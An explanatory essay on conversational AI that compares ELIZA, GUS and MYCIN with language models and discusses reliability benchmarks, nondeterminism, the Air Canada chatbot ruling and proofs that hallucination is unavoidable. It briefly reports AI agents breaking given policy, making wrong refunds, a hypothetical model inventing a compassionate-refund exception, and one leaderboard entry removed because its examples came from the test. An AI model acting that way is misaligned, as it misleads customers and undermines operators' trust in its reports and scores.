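# Deep learning, expert systems and hybrids in conversational AI

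## Two ways to build a system that converses

Conversational AI covers programs that people can talk or write to in ordinary language. Some of these programs are made for chatting. Others, which researchers call task-oriented, are made for tasks such as booking a flight or answering a question about a bill. Both kinds have to turn a person's words into something a computer can act on, and then produce a sensible reply.

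Since the 1960s, people have built conversational systems in two main ways. In a rule-based system, people write rules that specify how to answer messages that fit certain patterns. An expert system is a rule-based program that draws conclusions by applying rules from human specialists, such as physicians. A neural system instead learns its behaviour from example data. It is a network of simple computing units with a very large set of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the outputs are good enough. Deep learning uses networks with many layers, and its best-known products are the large language models (LLMs) behind today's chat assistants. A hybrid system uses both hand-built knowledge and learned components to shape its replies.

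### Keywords and frames

The first famous conversational program was ELIZA, which Joseph Weizenbaum wrote at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In *ELIZA*, Weizenbaum (1966) explained the whole mechanism, partly so that it would no longer seem magical. The program scans a typed sentence from left to right and looks up each word in a small dictionary of keywords. Each keyword has a rank, and the highest-ranked one in the sentence determines how ELIZA replies. In "I know everybody laughed at me", both "I" and "everybody" are keywords. Weizenbaum ranked "everybody" higher because he thought people who use the word usually have someone particular in mind. ELIZA therefore replies "Who in particular are you thinking of" rather than "You say you know everybody laughed at you".

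Each keyword has decomposition templates, which cut the sentence into pieces, and reassembly templates, which build a reply from them. In Weizenbaum's example, the decomposition template (0 YOU 0 ME), where 0 stands for any number of words, splits "It seems that you hate me" into "It seems that", "you", "hate" and "me". The reassembly template (WHAT MAKES YOU THINK I 3 YOU) has a slot for the third piece, so the program prints "What makes you think I hate you". It would do the same with any other words between "you" and "me", because the procedure doesn't depend on what they mean. If the same decomposition template matches again later, ELIZA uses the next reassembly template in the list so that it doesn't repeat itself too soon.

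When a sentence contains no keyword, ELIZA replies with a stock remark such as "Please go on" or returns to something the user said earlier, a trick that impressed people. To make this possible, it stores a reworked copy of the sentence whenever "my" is the top keyword. In the published conversation, a woman says early on that her boyfriend made her come here. Many lines later she types only "Bullies", which matches no keyword, and ELIZA asks whether that has anything to do with her boyfriend making her come here.

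All of this knowledge sits in a script, separate from the program, so anyone could write a new script for another subject or language. The script that became famous imitates a psychotherapist. Weizenbaum chose that role because a therapist can "assume the pose of knowing almost nothing of the real world" without seeming odd. The imitation worked well enough that some people were hard to convince that no human was typing. Weizenbaum was not impressed. He argued that the real test of understanding is whether a listener can draw valid conclusions from what it hears, and ELIZA discarded nearly all of its input.

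GUS, a 1977 program, planned simple trips by air and stored what the client told it. *Chatbots & Dialogue Systems*, a chapter of Jurafsky and Martin's textbook (2020), describes its central device, the frame, which is a form whose blanks are called slots. Each slot accepts one kind of value and has a question attached. For example, the destination slot takes a city and has the question "Where are you going?" The program asks about an empty slot, fills every slot the answer covers, and skips the questions it no longer needs. Once it has enough information, it searches a database of flights and reports the result in a ready-made sentence.

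In the transcript that Jurafsky and Martin reproduce, the client says "I want to go to San Diego on May 28", which fills the destination and date slots at once. GUS asks for a departure time. The client instead gives an arrival time, before 10 am, and GUS proposes a flight that lands at 9.15. The client then asks about the next flight before settling on "the first one". GUS could handle these turns because its designers had anticipated them. It used hand-written rules to pick out the slot values. A modern equivalent for an alarm clock might accept only "wake me up", "set an alarm" or "get me up".

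Jurafsky and Martin (2026) write in *Frame-Based Dialogue Systems* that the frame-based design was dominant in industry for over 30 years. Stanford University lecture slides describe Amazon's Alexa as roughly following this design.

### MYCIN, a program that asked the questions

Neither ELIZA nor GUS did much reasoning. MYCIN, an expert system developed at Stanford in the 1970s, reasoned about bacterial infections and recommended antibiotics. It did this through a conversation in which the program asked questions and the physician answered. In a sample consultation from van Melle's *The Structure of the MYCIN System*, it asks for the patient's name, sex and age, then whether the laboratory has grown any organisms from the patient's samples. When the physician gives the source of one sample as "BLOD", MYCIN corrects the spelling. After about fifty questions, it lists four organisms as likely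 causes of the infection and recommends a single drug, gentamicin, that covers all of them, with a dose based on body weight.

MYCIN generated those questions from its rules, which eventually numbered about 500, rather than from a prewritten list. Under Rule 36, a typical example, if an organism is gram-negative (a result of a standard staining test), rod-shaped and anaerobic, there is suggestive evidence that it is a *Bacteroides*, with a certainty factor of 0.6. Certainty factors range from −1 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). MYCIN gives the conditions as a group the certainty of the weakest one. If the stain has a certainty of 1, the shape 0.8 and the oxygen result 0.6, the group gets 0.6, and MYCIN weakens the rule's conclusion accordingly.

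MYCIN applies such rules by backward chaining, which means it starts from the conclusion to be established and looks for rules that would establish it. *Details of the Consultation System* describes how a consultation begins with one goal rule, number 92. Under this rule, in effect, if some organism requires therapy, MYCIN should compile the possible drugs and pick the best.

Under Rule 90, an organism requires therapy if it is associated with significant disease. MYCIN therefore asks whether there are any organisms and must determine whether each is significant. Under Rule 38, an organism is probably significant if it came from a normally sterile part of the body. No rule can infer where the sample came from, so MYCIN asks the physician.

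Each question MYCIN asks comes from a condition in one of its rules. For laboratory results, it asks the physician first and tries to infer the answer only if the physician doesn't know. For matters of judgement, such as whether an organism is a contaminant, it tries its rules first. If a condition is false, MYCIN drops that rule and skips the questions that the rule's remaining conditions would have raised. *Rule-Based Expert Systems*, a teaching page from the University of Texas at Austin, summarizes the method without the certainty factors: if the goal is already known, stop; if a rule concludes it, try to prove that rule's conditions; otherwise, ask the user.

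Each of MYCIN's questions comes from a rule, so the system can explain a question when the physician types WHY instead of an answer. In *Methods for Generating Explanations*, Scott, Clancey and colleagues give an example in which MYCIN asks whether a patient caught an infection in hospital. Typing WHY displays rule 37 in English, with the conditions already established, the one still open, and the conclusion the rule would allow about the organism's category. Typing WHY again moves up one level to rule 3, which needs that category to identify the organism.

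The physician uses the command HOW to ask how MYCIN arrived at a conclusion or where it got a piece of information. If the physician asks how it established the organism's response to oxygen, MYCIN cites rule 27. If the physician asks where it got the result of the gram stain, it prints "You said so" and the number of the question.

These explanations are faithful because they display the rules that the program is applying, but they don't explain why a rule is good medicine. MYCIN also understood little English. It matched answers against lists of expected replies and synonyms, and, as van Melle describes, it handled free questions by looking for keywords. Its language processing was closer to ELIZA's than its medical reasoning would suggest.

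### How a language model produces a reply

A language model predicts the next piece of text. It contains no list of keywords, no frame and no rules of this sort. Jurafsky and Martin (2026) describe the process in detail in the current draft of their textbook, *Speech and Language Processing*.

The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. In English most tokens are roughly whole words, but one 12-word German sentence in the book becomes 27 tokens. The model then turns each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Tokens with similar meanings get similar lists. The layers of the network combine these numbers using the weights and output a probability for every token that could come next.

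In the book's example, the text so far is "So long and thanks for", and the network gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. The program draws one at random according to these probabilities. If it draws "all", it adds that to the text and runs the network again on the longer text, and this time "the" gets 0.77. The program produces a whole reply by repeating this step, one token at a time.

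How random the draw is depends on a setting called temperature. The network gives each candidate token $w$ a score $s(w)$, and, as University of Washington's *Large Language Models* lecture sets out, the temperature $T$ enters when the program turns the scores into probabilities:

$$P_T(w) = \frac{e^{s(w)/T}}{\sum_{w'} e^{s(w')/T}}$$

If the four probabilities above are the result at $T = 1$, with no other candidates, then lowering $T$ to 0.5 raises the probability of "all" from 0.44 to about 0.58 and reduces that of "that" from 0.08 to about 0.02. As $T$ approaches zero, the program always takes the most likely token. In principle it is then deterministic, giving the same output for the same input, though that output can still be wrong.

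The weights come from training, which Jurafsky and Martin divide into four stages. In pretraining, the model repeatedly predicts the next token in an enormous body of text, much of it from the web, and the training program adjusts the weights to make the correct token more likely. The model picks up most of its knowledge in this stage, because knowledge improves its predictions. For example, it can better predict what follows "Who wrote *The Origin of Species*?" if its weights encode that Darwin wrote the book.

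The next stage, instruction tuning, trains the model on many requests paired with good responses. Preference alignment then uses pairs of responses to the same request, one chosen and one rejected, to train the model to favour the chosen kind. The last stage is reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics, which improves the model's multi-step reasoning. These later stages change which replies are likely, but the model still produces them token by token.

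Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from 2024, is far larger than MYCIN, with 405 billion weights and more than 15 trillion tokens of training text. It contains no explicit rules that a WHY command could print. A user can ask a language model why it gave an answer and will get a fluent explanation, but the model generates that explanation in the same way as the answer, and it may not describe what happened in the network. Researchers have found some recognisable structure inside language models, such as components that link a verb to its object, but this is still far from a readable list of rules.

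Wahde and Virgolin (2022), in *Conversational Agents*, think the real division is between interpretable systems, built from parts a person can read, and black boxes, whose behaviour depends on huge numbers of parameters acting together. They object to contrasting "rule-based" systems with "AI", because rules have always been a part of AI and machine learning can help to build rule-based systems.

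### A passenger wants a refund

Suppose an airline refunds a ticket in full within 24 hours of booking, and after that only if the fare is flexible or the airline cancelled the flight. The policy is realistic. According to the US Department of Transportation's *Buying a Ticket*, free 24-hour cancellation is one of two options airlines must choose between for tickets bought at least a week before departure, and a separate department rule makes refunds automatic for cancelled flights.

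A condition like this, set by the organisation and binding on the system, is a business rule. Written out, it is short:

IF the passenger booked no more than 24 hours ago, OR the fare is flexible, OR the airline cancelled the flight, THEN refund in full. OTHERWISE do not refund.

Now a passenger writes: "My mum's in hospital, I booked last night, can I get out of this?"

A person at the desk sees at once that this is a request to cancel and get a refund. ELIZA, running its original script, does not identify the request. The user first has to leave out the question mark, because on Weizenbaum's machine it deleted the line. The scan then finds "My", a keyword of rank 2, and changes it to "your". When ELIZA reaches a comma after a keyword, it discards the rest of the message, so the booking and the request are both lost. The script has special replies for family members, but "mum's" is not in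 its dictionary, so what remains goes through a general template and the program prints "YOUR MUM'S IN HOSPITAL".

Scripted systems tend to fail on wording that their authors didn't foresee, a weakness called brittleness. Suppose an airline's script detects refund requests by searching for "refund", "cancel my flight" and "money back". A passenger who asks to "get out of" a trip they "booked" matches none of these phrases. If the script treats "booked" as a sign that someone wants to book, it replies, "Where do you want to go?" The author can add "get out of" to the refund patterns, but then someone who asks "Can I get out of Boston before noon?" is sent to the refund procedure.

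If the request does reach the right procedure, the rest is easy. A frame in the style of GUS would need four slots, and the passenger has to supply only one of them:

| Slot | Value | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Ticket | booking reference | the passenger |
| Time of booking | date and time | reservation record |
| Fare | flexible or not | reservation record |
| Airline cancelled the flight | yes or no | flight records |

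The refund depends on exactly when the passenger booked. Suppose the passenger bought an ordinary, inflexible ticket at 9 p.m. on Monday. A request made at 10 a.m. on Tuesday, 13 hours later, qualifies for a refund, but one made at 11 p.m. that day, 26 hours after booking, does not. The passenger could truthfully say "I booked last night" at either time. A program that looks up the record and applies the rule gets both cases right, regardless of the mother's illness, and can show which condition decided each one.

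A language model has little trouble with the wording because its training text contains many examples of people trying to get out of things. It will most likely treat the message as a request to cancel, and it will probably begin with something kind about the mother, which the script did not do. It could plausibly then offer to refund the ticket "on compassionate grounds", since many businesses make exceptions for family emergencies. This airline doesn't, so the offer would look like good customer service but would be a hallucination, a fluent statement that is false or has no basis in the model's sources.

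On Tuesday morning the invented exception costs no one any money, since the passenger is owed the refund anyway. On Tuesday night the airline must either pay a refund it doesn't owe or break a promise to someone with a parent in hospital. The model could also make a less obvious mistake by treating "last night" as "within 24 hours" without checking. Jurafsky and Martin note that language models tend not to ask clarifying questions and so make wrong assumptions about what users want.

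The airline would put its policy in the text that the model receives with each message. This makes the correct reply much more likely, but it doesn't add a step that checks the reply against the policy before the passenger sees it.

### The argument for combining them

The obvious remedy is to let the language model read the message and let the rule decide about the money. Behind it stands a general argument, which comes up again and again among people who build these systems:

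1. Neural systems will never be fully reliable.
2. Hand-built knowledge is expensive to write and to keep up to date.
3. Each approach is strong where the other is weak.
4. Therefore builders should combine the two.

The refund case may suit this argument too well, so the following sections test each premise separately. The first premise, with its "never" and "fully", is much stronger than the claim that today's models make mistakes. The second has long experience behind it. Jurafsky and Martin, writing about GUS and its descendants, say that hand-written rules have high precision but are slow and expensive to create and miss inputs. The airline's rule took only two sentences to write, though, so the expense must depend heavily on what the rules have to express.

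The third premise is the hardest to judge from an example. Even if it holds, a combined system can have the weaknesses of its parts as well as their strengths. If the language model interprets "get out of this" as a request to travel on another day, the program will correctly and consistently apply the rule for changing dates to a passenger who wanted a refund.

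## What it means for a conversational system to be reliable

In arguments about conversational AI, "reliable" can refer to at least five properties, and nobody can test the claim that neural systems will never be fully reliable without first defining the word. For example, a program that applies the date-change rule to every passenger who wanted a refund is consistently wrong, but its developers might still call it reliable because they know exactly what it will do.

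Accuracy is the share of requests that a system handles correctly. Consistency means giving the same result when a request is repeated, and robustness to rewording means giving that result even when the customer words the request differently. Predictability means that someone can tell in advance how the system will behave, or at least which requests it will probably get wrong. Abstention is declining to answer or passing the case to a person. A system abstains well if it hands over the cases it would have got wrong and handles the rest itself.

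Suppose the airline with the 24-hour refund rule has a choice of four bots:

- The inverted bot understands every message but has the rule backwards. It refuses passengers who qualify for a refund and pays those who don't.
- The variable bot is a language model that gets each case right 95% of the time, with its errors scattered at random.
- The referral bot answers every message with "Please call our service desk".
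- The keyword bot applies the correct rule to any message containing "refund", "cancel my flight" or "money back", and treats every other message as a new booking.

| Bot | Accuracy | Consistency | Robustness to rewording | Predictability | Abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted | 0% | perfect | perfect | perfect | never hands over |
| Variable | 95% | imperfect | depends on the model | good on average, poor for a single case | useful only if it can detect its own errors |
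| Referral | 0% | perfect | perfect | perfect | hands over everything |
| Keyword | 100% on expected wording | perfect | poor | good for anyone who has read the script | never hands over |

The inverted bot scores perfectly in three columns, so determinism alone is a weak argument for rules. Determinism does have one practical advantage, since a single edit corrects the mistake for every passenger once somebody notices it. The referral bot never makes a false statement, so a test that counted only false statements would rank it first, even though it saves the airline no work.

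The rule-based keyword bot fails even though its rule is correct, because it is brittle. Anyone can work out from its script how it will reply to a given sentence, but the airline doesn't know in advance how often it will fail, because the script doesn't show which sentences passengers will write.

### Succeeding every time

Most tests of AI systems report accuracy from one attempt at each task. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) is a customer-service test that repeats each task several times, because a company with millions of customers needs the same request to produce the same result.

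In each task, one language model plays a customer, following a private brief, and the model under test plays the service agent. In one retail task, the customer is Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If the shop can do only the return or only the exchanges, she prefers whichever saves her more money, and she wants to know both amounts. The agent has a written policy and functions for reading and changing the shop's database, but it can't see the brief, so it must find out what she wants by asking.

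When the conversation ends, a program compares the database with the only final state that the policy and the brief allow. Here the only permitted change is the return of the water bottle, with the refund going to the right credit card. The agent's messages must also contain the figures 54.04 and 41.64, but the agent can otherwise phrase them as it likes.

This check is fast and objective, but it misses some breaches of policy. An agent still passes if it processes the return without first asking the customer to confirm. The referral bot would also pass any task in which the policy forbids what the customer wants, unless the task requires particular information in the reply.

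Yao and colleagues wrote 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks and proposed a measure called pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds at the same task in all of k separate attempts, averaged over the tasks. People who test code-writing models often use pass@k instead, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Pass@k makes sense for a programmer who can run all the attempts and keep one that works, but a customer with a refund request gets only one conversation.

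If an agent attempts a task $n$ times and succeeds $c$ times, the estimate is

$$\text{pass}^k = \mathbb{E}_{\text{task}}\left[\binom{c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}\right]$$

The fraction is the share of the possible selections of $k$ attempts from the $n$ recorded that contain only successes. For six successes in eight attempts and $k = 2$, it is 15/28, or about 54%. Squaring 6/8 gives 56%, but this shortcut overestimates on average.

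How fast pass^k falls as k grows depends on how failures are spread across tasks. An agent with a 95% chance of success on every task has a $0.95^8$ chance, about 66%, of succeeding eight times in a row. An agent that always succeeds on 90% of the tasks and succeeds half the time on the other 10% also averages 95%, but its pass^8 is about 90%, because it fails only on the difficult tenth. The second agent is also much easier to manage, because the airline can find out which requests give it trouble and send those to a person. The first agent is equally likely to fail on any request, so the airline has no basis for choosing which ones to send.

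For a given average pass rate, pass^k is lowest when all tasks are equally hard, and it equals the average when the agent always passes or always fails each task. The first results from τ-bench lay between these limits. GPT-4o, the best of 12 models in 2024, passed 61.2% of the retail tasks and 35.2% of the airline tasks on average. Its pass^8 in retail was about 25%. It would have been 2% if the tasks had been equally hard, so GPT-4o must have passed some tasks almost every time.

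Yao and colleagues also removed the written policy from the agent's instructions. GPT-4o's retail score fell by only 4.4 points, which suggests it had mostly relied on common sense about shops. In the same comparison, its airline score fell from 33.2% to 10.8%, because the airline's rules on baggage and changes are harder to guess. A model therefore depends most on the written policy where the policy differs from common practice, as when an airline makes no exception for a hospital emergency.

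GPT-4o sometimes broke the policy it was given. The researchers attributed 36 of the retail failures they examined to the agent, and a quarter of these were wrong decisions of this kind. In one, the policy allowed only one exchange per order and required the agent to list all the items to be exchanged first. The agent exchanged one item straight away and then could not exchange the other. More than half of the 36 failures involved wrong details or wrong information, such as an incorrect total price.

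### Faulty answer keys and newer scores

Some of the airline failures were caused by errors in the test, which other researchers later found in 24 of the 50 airline tasks. A Princeton University dashboard, *τ-bench (airline, clean)*, lists the faults, including answer keys that required an agent to cancel flights when the policy forbade it, so an agent that followed the policy failed. The university's older leaderboard, *TAU-bench Airline*, had a different problem, and in December 2025 its operators removed one agent's results because the agent's worked examples came from the test itself.

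On the 26 sound tasks, models do much better than the 2024 figures suggest. The dashboard page *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* lists an accuracy of 79.5% for that 2026 model.

One successor to the test is τ²-bench, which *MUA-RL* (2025) describes as adding 114 telecom tasks in which the customer can also act on the system, as happens in technical support. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 solve nearly all of these, with scores of 99.3% and 98.9% according to *Tau2 Telecom* from the score aggregator LLM Stats. In retail, LLM Stats' *Tau2 Retail* ranks Claude Opus 4.6 first with 91.9%.

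A newer banking test, *τ³-Banking*, is harder because agents must find the information they need in unstructured documents. Artificial Analysis lists Qwen3.8 Max first, with 51.3%, followed closely by Grok 4.6 and Muse Spark 1.3. None of these three is among the strongest models of late 2026, so the top score may already be out of date.

If these scores are averages over single attempts, they don't show how consistently a system succeeds when it repeats the same task. An average of 99.3% means that pass^8 is at least 94.5%, which is good. With the retail average of 91.9%, pass^8 could be anywhere from 51% to 92%.

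### Measuring the properties separately

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took their approach from aviation, nuclear power and similar fields, where engineers care about how a system fails as well as how often. They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on the 26 sound airline tasks and on GAIA, 165 general tasks involving web browsing and files.

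Each model attempted each task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions in five ways, made the tools fail with a probability of 20%, changed the format of the data, and asked the model after each task how confident it was. They concluded that two years of large gains in accuracy had brought only small gains in reliability. Reliability improved moderately on the airline tasks and barely on GAIA.

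That conclusion depends partly on the formula for consistency. If a model passes a task in a proportion $p$ of its attempts, its score for that task is $(2p-1)^2$. This is 1 if the model always passes, 0 if it passes half the time, and 1 again if it always fails, so the inverted bot would get a perfect score. Real agents show the same effect. In one snapshot of the dashboard, an agent with 32.1% accuracy has a consistency of 0.69, while another with 78.5% accuracy has a consistency of 0.50.

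Rabanser and colleagues deliberately chose a consistency measure that doesn't depend on accuracy. As a result, when a model goes from never solving a task to solving it half the time, its consistency score for that task drops to zero. Some of the slow progress they report could therefore come from models beginning to solve harder tasks.

GPT-5.5 has a consistency of 0.829 on the airline tasks. Together with its accuracy, this implies that it would succeed in both of two attempts at a task about three-quarters of the time. That is higher than the 63% expected if all the tasks were equally hard for it, so most of its failures recur on the same tasks.

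The robustness results show that learned models can be brittle, as rule-based systems can. Most models coped well with broken tools and changed data formats, but many did worse when the researchers merely rephrased the instructions. Rabanser and colleagues give "cancel my subscription" and "end my plan" as an example of two requests that a system must treat alike.

The newest models did somewhat better, and GPT-5.5 scored 1.000 for rewording on the airline tasks. This score is the accuracy on reworded tasks divided by the accuracy on the originals, capped at 1. Rewording therefore did not lower GPT-5.5's overall accuracy, though results on individual tasks may still have differed.

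The researchers also used a language model to look for breaches of the airline's constraints. The newest models committed far fewer breaches than the older ones. Across all the models, the most common breach was a wrong charge or refund, the kind of decision that a two-sentence rule gets right.

### Why the same question gets different answers

The obvious source of variation in a system's replies is sampling, the random draw of each token. An operator can turn off sampling by setting the temperature to zero, but in practice the replies still vary.

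Horace He's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025, traced the remaining variation to the way servers group their work. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions can change the final result. In a typical programming language, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1.

A server runs many users' requests through the network together in a batch, and the software adds the numbers in whatever order is fastest for that batch size, which depends on how busy the server is. The order can slightly change the results. When two tokens have almost equal scores, that small difference can change which one scores higher, and the model then continues from a different text. A passenger's reply can therefore depend on how many other people are writing at that moment, even though no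 information passes between the conversations.

He asked an open model, Qwen3-235B, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different replies. All 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 placed Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and 8 in "New York City".

Horace He fixed this by rewriting three of the network's operations so that they always add numbers in the same order, whatever the batch size. After that, all 1,000 replies were identical. The rewritten operations were slower. In a separate test on a smaller model, 1,000 short replies took 42 seconds instead of 26.

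An operator can thus remove run-to-run variation from a neural system, though doing so has drawbacks, so this variation alone does not show that such a system can never be reliable. Both answers about Feynman's birthplace were correct. Wrong answers are a harder problem, because making a model repeat itself exactly does not correct them.

Deterministic output also does little to help when customers word things differently. In the original τ-bench experiments, the agent ran at temperature 0 but the simulated customer ran at temperature 1, so the customer's wording changed from one attempt to the next. The low pass^8 therefore reflects a lack of robustness as well as consistency, and identical batches would have fixed only part of the problem.

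### Behaviour specified in advance

Companies that built telephone speech systems wanted a stricter kind of predictability. Pieraccini and Huerta call it VUI-completeness, after "voice user interface", in *Where Do We Go from Here?* (2008, expanded from a 2005 workshop paper). Designers must specify the system's behaviour for every possible situation, and "no unpredictable user input should ever lead to unforeseeable behaviour". A call may therefore end either with the caller completing the task as designed or with the system falling back on a prepared alternative, such as transferring the call to an operator.

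The designers drew a graph of every state a conversation could be in, with the conditions for moving between states, the exact wording of each prompt and the kinds of answer the system would accept. The client then approved this design. Research systems were rarely specified this fully, because they aimed to let people speak freely, and nobody could list everything that might follow.

Designers of commercial systems restricted what callers were likely to say. A prompt asked for one specific piece of information, and the speech recogniser was set to recognise only answers to it. Pieraccini and Huerta argued that, with the technology of the time, callers completed more tasks this way than in free conversation.

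Asking callers to choose from a list of options didn't work everywhere. Most callers to a computer help desk couldn't say whether their problem was "hardware, software, or networking", so companies asked them an open question and used a statistical classifier to assign the answer to one of a fixed set of categories. Designers could still specify what happened in each category, but they could no longer be certain which category a given sentence would end up in.

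Paek (2006), in *Reinforcement Learning for Spoken Dialogue Systems*, explained why developers resisted letting the dialogue manager itself, the component that chooses what the system does next, learn from data. If a customer complains about one strange action, a developer can find and change the condition that caused it in hand-written code. In a learned manager "everything is interwoven", and correcting one action may mean adjusting the rewards or the set of states and retraining the manager. Paek, who worked at Microsoft Research, also wrote that hand-written strategies were slow to produce and prone to human error. Developers preferred them because they could find and correct the errors.

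Two years later, Paek and Pieraccini's *Automating spoken dialogue management design using machine learning* examined how far learning could help companies that had to deliver a finished product. According to Vaht's seminar slides of the same title, they favoured a compromise in which developers keep control of the overall flow and learning handles smaller choices, such as which of several prompts works best.

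According to Orange's *From research to industry*, developers of voice applications kept choosing simple, readable systems even though researchers at the telecoms company had shown that learning could halve the number of failed dialogues. The developers gave up accuracy for control and predictability, which may have been the right choice if failures they could explain to a client did less damage than failures they couldn't.

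A complete specification only guarantees that somebody has decided what should happen in each situation, and that decision can still be a bad one. For example, a system that transfers half its callers to an operator can have a complete specification.

### Knowing when to hand over

No one can draw such a graph for a language model that can accept and produce any sentence. An operator can still try to predict which of the model's answers are likely to be wrong, if its confidence is informative enough.

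Rabanser and colleagues measure two aspects of this. A model is well calibrated if it succeeds on about 80% of the tasks for which it reports 80% confidence, and likewise at other levels. It discriminates well if it is more confident when it succeeds than when it fails. A model that succeeds on 80% of all tasks and reports 80% confidence every time is perfectly calibrated, but its reports don't help anyone choose which cases to hand over.

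Suppose the variable bot handles 1,000 refund requests and gets 50 wrong, and the airline's staff can deal with 100 of them. If staff take 100 at random, they will catch about 5 of the errors, and about 45 of the 900 requests left to the bot will be wrong, which is still 5%. If they take the 100 in which the bot is least confident, and these include 30 of the errors, only 20 of the remaining 900 will be wrong, or 2.2%. A fair report on such a system should give both the share of requests it answers and the error rate among those answers, because the referral bot makes no errors only by answering no requests.

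Rabanser and colleagues found that calibration has improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination has generally improved on the airline tasks but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. GPT-5.5 scores 0.72 for discrimination on the airline tasks, which means there is a 72% chance that it was more confident in a randomly chosen success than in a randomly chosen failure, compared with 50% for guessing. That would help the airline choose its 100 cases, but many errors would still get through.

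The timing of the confidence report also matters. The researchers asked the model for its confidence after it had finished the task, which would be too late to stop an agent from paying a wrong refund.

How reliable a conversational system must be depends on whether someone checks its work, and customer-service bots usually work unsupervised. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent which succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant to a person who reviews its work, yet unacceptable on its own.

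### Who pays for a wrong answer

When no one checks a chatbot's answers, errors affect the customer first, but the company may later have to pay for them, as in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares on 11 November 2022, the day their grandmother died. It replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of their ticket's issue date. The words "bereavement fares" in the reply linked to a page with the airline's actual policy, which ruled out applications after travel.

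Moffatt paid C$1,630.36 for two flights and applied for the reduction within a week. An Air Canada representative later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline would not pay. It told the tribunal that it couldn't be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, called this "a remarkable submission". He held that Air Canada was responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from a fixed page or a chatbot, and that customers did not have to check one part of the site against another. He awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

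The decision is not evidence that language models in particular are unreliable, because Air Canada did not tell the tribunal what kind of chatbot it was, and the conversation took place almost three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. A badly worded or outdated scripted reply would have done the same harm, and every customer who asked the question would have received it. If the chatbot had given only the link, Air Canada would not have had to pay anything.

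Business Law Today, an American Bar Association publication, notes that the Air Canada ruling was not a court decision but calls it a useful reminder that companies remain liable for their AI tools. Rivers held the company to a milder standard than "fully reliable", which was to take reasonable care that what it tells customers is accurate and not misleading. Air Canada lost because it had not taken that care, and Rivers did not need to decide whether any chatbot could be free of errors.

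## Whether neural systems must always make some errors

The first premise of the argument for combining neural systems with rules is that neural systems will never be fully reliable, a claim Rivers did not need to assess to decide the Air Canada case. Some defend this premise by citing mathematical proofs that language models must produce false statements. Others, above all the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, argue from experience that learned systems fail on cases unlike their training data. A more recent explanation for the errors is that developers score models in a way that rewards guessing. If so, better scoring could reduce much of the unreliability, and "never" is too strong.

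One proof that neural systems must make some errors is almost trivial. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, point out that a model which gives every possible text some probability will occasionally produce a false one. Language models give every text some probability because the formula that turns their scores into probabilities never gives exactly zero. But the false text might appear only once in a trillion replies, and setting the temperature to zero removes the random draw. To matter in practice, a proof has to show how often errors occur, or at least that they occur without randomness.

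### A truth built to contradict every model

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, consider only a language model's inputs and outputs. They treat the model as a computable function, a procedure that always finishes and turns each string of text into another. They assume a "ground truth" function $f$ that gives the single correct output $f(s)$ for every input $s$. By their definition, a model hallucinates if, however many examples of $f$ it has trained on, its output differs from $f(s)$ for at least one input $s$.

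Their proof uses diagonalisation, the technique with which Georg Cantor showed that some infinite sets are larger than others. List all the models and all the possible questions, and fill in a table with the answers. Then define the truth so that it contradicts model A on question 1, model B on question 2, and so on down the diagonal:

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | **yes** | no | no |
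| Model B | no | **no** | yes |
| Model C | yes | yes | **yes** |
| Truth, by construction | no | yes | no |

Every model on the list is now wrong about at least one question. The list can be infinite and can include every stage of every model's training. When answers can be any string, Xu and colleagues can also choose a correct answer to each question that differs from the answers of all the models listed so far, which makes every model wrong about infinitely many questions.

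The proof is valid, but it constructs the truth, $f$, so that the models it considers get some answers wrong. Since $f$ is computable, a program that computes it would answer every question correctly. The theorem rules out a single training procedure that would produce a perfect model whatever the truth turned out to be. An airline doesn't need such a procedure, because its refund policy is one particular function, and the theorem doesn't rule out a model that computes it.

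Xu and colleagues also list specific tasks on which they expect models to fail, such as writing out every string of $n$ letters from a two-letter alphabet. At $n = 30$ there are more than a billion such strings, so any program would take some time to write them out. They conclude that nobody can leave safety-critical decisions to language models without outside aids. That may be good advice, but it doesn't follow from their theorem, which is about a truth constructed so that the models get it wrong.

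The theorem also gives no reason to prefer rules. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (Suzuki, He and colleagues, 2025) defines a language model as any deterministic program that turns text into text, and counts ELIZA as an early example. The same construction yields a truth that MYCIN gets wrong infinitely often. Xu and colleagues exempt models that consult databases or logic programs, because these supply information about $f$ beyond the training examples. That information helps with any $f$ that the database describes. But a neural network with a fixed database and a set of rules is still one program, so a mathematician could construct another truth that it gets wrong.

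Suzuki and colleagues' main reply is that infinitely many errors can still be extremely rare. Suppose a bot fails on every message longer than 100,000 words and on no others. There are infinitely many such messages, but an airline will probably never receive one. They prove that developers can bring the probability of a hallucination as close to zero as they like, given enough good training data, a suitable learning method and some knowledge of how long inputs tend to be. This result is also less practical than it sounds, because they assume nothing about patterns in language, so the data required could be far more than anyone has.

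### Facts that appear once in training

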